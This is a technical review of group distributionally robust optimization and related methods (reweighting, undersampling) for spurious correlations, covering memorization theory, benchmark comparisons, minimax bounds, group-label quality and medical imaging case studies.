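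Their explanation is that a large model can reach zero training error in two ways. It can classify by the background and memorize the exceptions, or classify by the bird and memorize the images where the bird is hard to recognize. Training tends to find the solution that requires less memorization.

The synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, and a spurious feature, analogous to the background in a bird photo, matches the label in 90% of them. A model that relies on this feature has to memorize the remaining 300 or so. The core feature, analogous to the bird itself, is noisy, and even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of examples wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorize. Relying on the spurious feature therefore requires less memorization. If that feature matched the label only half the time, it would leave 1,500 examples to memorize, and relying on the core feature would require less.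 Consistent with this, larger models in the experiments stopped doing worse on the worst group once the groups were balanced.

The team proved that the capacity to memorize training examples can raise worst-group error in a simplified linear model. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the model with the smallest parameters among those that separate the training data, and each memorized example makes the parameters larger. When minority examples are rare enough and the spurious feature is precise enough, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model that cannot memorize can stay below a quarter.

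Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, ran a similar simulation with and without random detail in the inputs that could identify individual examples. Without this detail, ERM learned the spurious feature first, but the remaining errors on the minority then pushed it towards the core feature. With it, the model memorized the minority and its training loss fell to zero, so no errors remained to push it towards the core feature.

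Direct evidence from inside real networks is weaker. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues switched off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by at most about 2 points in the majority groups. They conclude that a few channels store the minority examples. But their model correctly classified only 48% of the training images of landbirds on water, so it had not memorized most of that group.

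### Why reweighting ends where ERM does

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings, reweighting the groups ultimately makes no difference, so it can't be relied on to reduce memorization. Their theorem covers any method, including group DRO, that gives each training example a weight, which may change over time, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss.

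The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so every update moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable this way fits all the labels. Any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at that point, as does ERM. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

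Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks with squared loss, provided the example weights converge to positive values. They also showed that if a wide network trained with a weight penalty still gets its training loss below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most about a constant times √ε. A penalty therefore has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably before reweighting can have much effect, which is consistent with the large values of λ in the 2020 experiments.

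For classification with the logistic loss, their result without a penalty covers only linear models. The parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With a penalty too weak to affect the fit, a wide network also agrees with a max-margin classifier wherever that classifier is confident enough.

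These theorems describe training without early stopping, in networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. A ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes over the data meets neither condition, so the 17-point difference on Waterbirds does not contradict them. Still, the theorems make it unwise to rely on such a difference, which may shrink with further training.

### Changing the loss instead

Hashimoto also co-wrote *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021), which attributes the failure to the shape of the usual classification loss rather than to overparameterization. An example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and for a large margin z the cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-z}$. Multiplying this loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or 4.6, which becomes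 negligible as training continues and the margins grow without limit. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, an example with a weight of 100 needs a margin 100 times as large as one with a weight of 1 to reach the same weighted loss, and that ratio matters however long training lasts.

They tested such a loss on a 2% subset of CelebA with only 33 blond men, and on an unbalanced set of cat and dog pictures. They trained all models without regularization, past the point of fitting every training example. Weighting had little effect with cross-entropy but helped with the new loss, which had up to 9 points higher test accuracy. On CelebA they also combined group DRO with the new loss and with a rival loss designed for unbalanced data, and worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher with the new loss. Group weights can therefore affect the model without strong regularization, although early stopping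 still improved accuracy with both cross-entropy and the new loss.

### Larger pretrained models

The harm from model size also depends on the model's initialization and training method. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes with ERM. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI and no worse in CelebA. When training started from random parameters, size made little difference. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found the harm under reweighting and reported that ERM had poor worst-group error at every size, so these results do not refute theirs. They do make a larger pretrained model a reasonable choice when group labels are missing. When group labels are available, Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO.

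LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, come closer to the original question because they balanced the classes and varied the size of pretrained models, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among those that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without one, larger models did no better or did worse. On CelebA and a dataset of online comments, giving more weight to the smaller class made worst-group accuracy collapse over long training, and well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent this. This evidence from newer architectures supports the 2020 finding about regularization, but it involves class weights rather than group DRO.

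Models with 100 million parameters are small by current standards, and neither study trained large models with group DRO, so it is uncertain how much regularization group DRO would need at billions of parameters. The zero-loss argument suggests that this depends less on model size than on whether the model fits its training data. Fine-tuning a large model for many passes on a few thousand labelled examples would probably leave almost no loss for the group weights to act on, whereas pretraining on vast amounts of text leaves plenty.

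## Group labels, minority data and use in practice

Anyone who has the group labels that group DRO requires could use them in a simpler way, by balancing the data. Sagawa and colleagues tested one version of this, upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often and minimizes the average loss. They included it when they compared ERM and group DRO at their best settings. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent with standard errors, were:

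| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

On the two image tasks, most of group DRO's improvement comes from weighting the groups equally. Upweighting alone achieves 24 of group DRO's 28-point gain on Waterbirds and 36 of its 41-point gain on CelebA. The remaining differences are about 2 and 1.5 times their standard errors, which is weak evidence that the worst-case objective matters on these tasks. On MultiNLI, group DRO beats upweighting by 13 points, about six times the standard error. Upweighting did slightly worse than ERM there, apparently because it overemphasized the smallest group at the expense of the others. Equal weights don't account for some groups being easier to fit than others.

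Better fixed weights might close the gap. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some weighting of the data. Without convexity, such a weighting may not exist. A simplified version of their counterexample has two training examples and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two examples, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. DRO picks the third model, but weighted training never does, because one of the examples must have a weight of at most 0.5, and the model that fails only on that example has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

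This can't happen with a convex loss. A model with parameters halfway between those of the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, so it would do better than the third. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving a problem equivalent to DRO.

### Undersampling and better-tuned baselines

A larger comparison was less favourable to group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, added undersampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation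 data with group labels. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Upweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Undersampling leaves only 224 training images in Waterbirds and about 5,500 in CelebA, less than 5% of each dataset. (The paper's table of group sizes swaps the labels for waterbirds and landbirds.) Still, undersampling's average is within 1.7 points of group DRO's, and one pass through the data was about seven times faster. The saving in total time can be smaller because undersampling may need more passes. On Waterbirds, it reached its best result after about 175 passes, compared with about 6 for group DRO.

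Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, undersampling averages 0.9 points more, and the differences between the methods that use group labels are within the variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Undersampling removes the correlation completely but discards more than 95% of the pairs, whereas group DRO can keep all the data and shift weight between groups. This is a conjecture, but a 9-point gap with little variation between runs needs some explanation.

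The ERM results are also much better than in 2020. Group DRO's advantage over ERM falls from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7.2 on CelebA, while on MultiNLI it stays at 10 or 11. The 2020 search used a fixed learning rate for each penalty strength, while Idrissi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size as well. This probably explains much of the change, so the 2020 gains on the image tasks are best read as gains over an ERM model with limited tuning.

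Another practical advantage of undersampling is that it hardly depends on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for upweighting, but only 1.5 for undersampling. This fits the theory that when a model fits all its training data, reweighting examples may leave the final model unchanged, while removing them can change it. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying undersampling first, which seems right unless the spurious correlation affects only a small part of the data.

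### Why discarding data costs so little

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2023), Hashimoto and his Stanford colleagues Chatterji and Haque asked whether the number of minority examples limits how well any method can perform, however it uses the rest of the data.

They study a classifier that chooses between two labels using a single feature between 0 and 1. The training data contain $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ examples from a majority group and $n_{\min}$ from a minority group, and the test data contain equal shares of both. They measure excess error, which is how much more often a classifier is wrong than the best possible classifier. Since any method can do well on some problem by luck, they consider each method's excess error on the problem where it does worst.

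In the first setting, label shift, the groups are the two classes, and only the proportions of the classes change between training and test. The one further assumption is smoothness: the density of each class at two points can differ by no more than the distance between the points. The lowest worst-case excess error that any method can achieve then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}} \;\le\; \text{excess error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

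where C is a constant. Halving either bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and the size of the majority group does not appear at all. To classify a point, one has to know which class is denser there. An unlimited supply of majority examples would reveal the majority density exactly, but the comparison would still depend on a minority density estimated from a few examples.

The upper bound comes from a simple method that undersamples the majority group, divides the feature's range into roughly $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and predicts the more common label in each bin. Undersampling is therefore as good as any method in this setting, up to a constant factor.

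In the second setting, covariate shift, the groups have different inputs but share the same relation between input and label, which must also vary smoothly. Majority examples can help here, provided that they resemble minority examples. Chatterji and colleagues measure the resemblance by an overlap τ, which is 0 when the groups share no inputs and 1 when their inputs have the same distribution. The lower bound becomes

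$$\frac{1}{200\,\big((2-\tau)\,n_{\min}+\tau\,n_{\mathrm{maj}}\big)^{1/3}}$$

With 1,000 minority and 100,000 majority examples, an overlap of 0.001 makes the sum in the brackets about 2,100, nearly all of it from the minority group. An overlap of 0.5 makes the sum 51,500 and reduces the bound to about a third of its value at 0.001. The majority group starts to matter when the overlap, τ, exceeds the ratio of minority to majority examples, here 0.01. Undersampling does not use the overlap, so a better method may exist when the overlap is large.

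The theorems are about rates, and their constants are too small to limit any particular dataset. With 1,000 minority examples, the lower bound for label shift is 1/6,000, or less than 0.02 percentage points. Real images also have far more than one feature, so the experiment is important, although it is small. Chatterji and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR10 images, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, split 80/20 between training and validation. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original proportions gained less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone. The team trained these networks with two kinds of weighted loss and reports similar conclusions for group DRO.

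They conclude that a method can reliably beat undersampling only if it uses more of the structure of the shift, and they list group DRO among the "general-purpose" methods that do not. In Waterbirds, for example, a waterbird looks the same on either background, so the 1,057 waterbirds on water contain most of what a model needs to recognize the 56 on land. Group DRO uses only each image's group label, so it cannot take this similarity into account. It can still beat undersampling on particular datasets, as it does on MultiNLI, without contradicting the theorems.

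If minority examples are so valuable, it makes sense to collect more of them, but the groups need not end up the same size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 different mixtures of four groups with normally distributed features. Equal groups gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixtures, some of them quite unbalanced, all reached at least 91.8%. These figures are averages over groups, not worst-group accuracies, but they suggest that going from nearly balanced to perfectly balanced groups may not be worth the effort.

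### Wrong, irrelevant and missing group labels

In the comparisons above, the groups matched the spurious correlation exactly. Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO on CelebA with groups that matched it only imperfectly. They replaced gender with wearing lipstick, a related attribute, and added four irrelevant ones (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face), which together with hair colour made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Group DRO therefore still works quite well with imperfect groups, but its 78.9% is no better than the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues later got from well-tuned ERM.

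For defining groups, a proxy for the right attribute is much better than a wrong attribute. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built versions of four datasets in which they knew the cause of the errors. In one, made from chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the spurious attribute was a pacemaker. The correlation between them held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. ERM models were less accurate for one sex on data with the same correlation, and the natural remedy would be to define the groups by sex.

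That remedy did not work. The figures below are the lower of the two accuracies for the second attribute (sex, in the X-rays), on test data without the spurious correlation. They are averages over group DRO and upweighting, in percent:

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 |
| Random groups | 69.3 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 |
| Label and second attribute | 69.9 |
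| Label and spurious attribute | 77.9 |
| Label and spurious attribute, half the group labels wrong | 74.1 |
| Label and both attributes | 79.2 |

Most patients of either sex fit the correlation, so reweighting the sexes cannot remove it. Groups that combine the label with the spurious attribute isolate the examples that break the correlation, so training can give those examples more weight. The drop of about one point from using the wrong groups is smaller than the variation between runs. But in 10 of 16 experiments with four methods, groups based on the second attribute alone lowered overall performance.

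Alloula and colleagues modelled this design on a real case. A system for reading chest X-rays worked better for one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and the wires of heart monitors. The model had used these as signs of disease, and they were more common in one sex. A gap in accuracy between two groups is a poor reason, on its own, to train on those groups, and it makes more sense to look for the cause first.

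Group labels are most valuable in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 10.4 for undersampling and 15.6 for ERM. Group DRO then averaged about 66%, less than the 73.5% of an ERM model chosen with group labels. A team that can label only a few thousand examples should therefore start with its validation set. If the training data have no group labels, balancing the classes by upweighting is a reasonable default. It averaged 76.2%. Undersampling the classes gave only 69.6%, perhaps because it discards some of the few examples in the rarest groups.

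### Two tests with very small groups

Medical datasets often have far fewer minority examples than Waterbirds. The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* imitated this with training sets of 800 images and validation sets of 200, in which a rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. (One real dataset, of ovarian follicles, was somewhat larger and less skewed.) The study applied group DRO with the true group labels and again with labels inferred by SpRAy, a tool that clusters images according to which parts of them influenced the model. SpRAy gave usable labels on only five of the nine datasets. Worst-group accuracies on those five, in percent, were:

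| Task and spurious feature | Before | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (two rare groups) | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Brightness of a square; background (one rare group) | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Maturity of follicles; size | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

Across the nine datasets, group DRO with true labels raised average worst-group accuracy from 22% to 48%. The best method averaged 63%, but it had much more help, because it generated new images and used an unbiased model to label them. The study applied group DRO to models already trained with ERM. Most of these models classified every training image correctly, so they had almost no loss left to reduce. Training with group DRO from the start might have worked better.

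For smiling, group DRO did far better with SpRAy's group labels than with the true ones, even though only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Chance in model selection probably explains this. With only two validation images from a group, a model that is right 70% of the time in that group has a 49% chance of a perfect score, while a better model can easily score 50%.

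In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) used group DRO to classify chest scans as healthy, COVID-19 or one of two types of lung cancer. They defined eight groups by sex and diagnosis. The smallest, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had 5 of the 734 training scans. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. They report an F1 score for this group of 0.46 with focal loss (a standard loss that emphasizes hard examples), 0.53 with plain group DRO, and 0.64 with group DRO with an added penalty for unequal group weights.

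These scores come from the 155 validation scans that the team also used to decide when to stop training. The other three penalty strengths gave 0.33, 0.38 and 0.32, all worse than no penalty. In the paper's equations, the penalty appears in neither the group-weight update nor the model's gradient, so the differences between strengths may be mostly chance. Plain group DRO may well help such patients, but a test on new scans would have to confirm it.

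The same team trained models to detect COVID-19 at four hospitals. At one hospital, every method had an F1 score near zero for COVID-19. The validation set had no COVID-19 scans from that hospital, so no model could have scored above zero there. Johnny and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to a difference in scanners or procedures.

### Reading a worst-group score

Suppose a hospital is considering a model with a worst-group accuracy of 90%, where each group is a combination of sex and diagnosis. If that figure is exact and the distribution of patients within each group doesn't change, the model's expected accuracy is at least 90% for any mixture of the groups, even if the hospital sees a much higher proportion of women with squamous cell carcinoma than the training data contained.

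The guarantee does not hold if the hospital buys a new scanner, which changes the images within every group, or if patients arrive with a disease that the groups leave out. It also does not protect a smaller population inside a group. The model could be right for 90% of women with squamous cell carcinoma but wrong for nearly all of those who also have an implant that obscures part of the scan.

The figure is also an estimate. If the worst group has 56 validation examples and the model gets 90% of them right, the standard error is

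$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{56}} \approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 900 examples from that group alone. If the developers used the same 56 examples to choose among 50 combinations of settings, the winner probably owes part of its score to luck, so the hospital should ask for results on separate test examples from every group.
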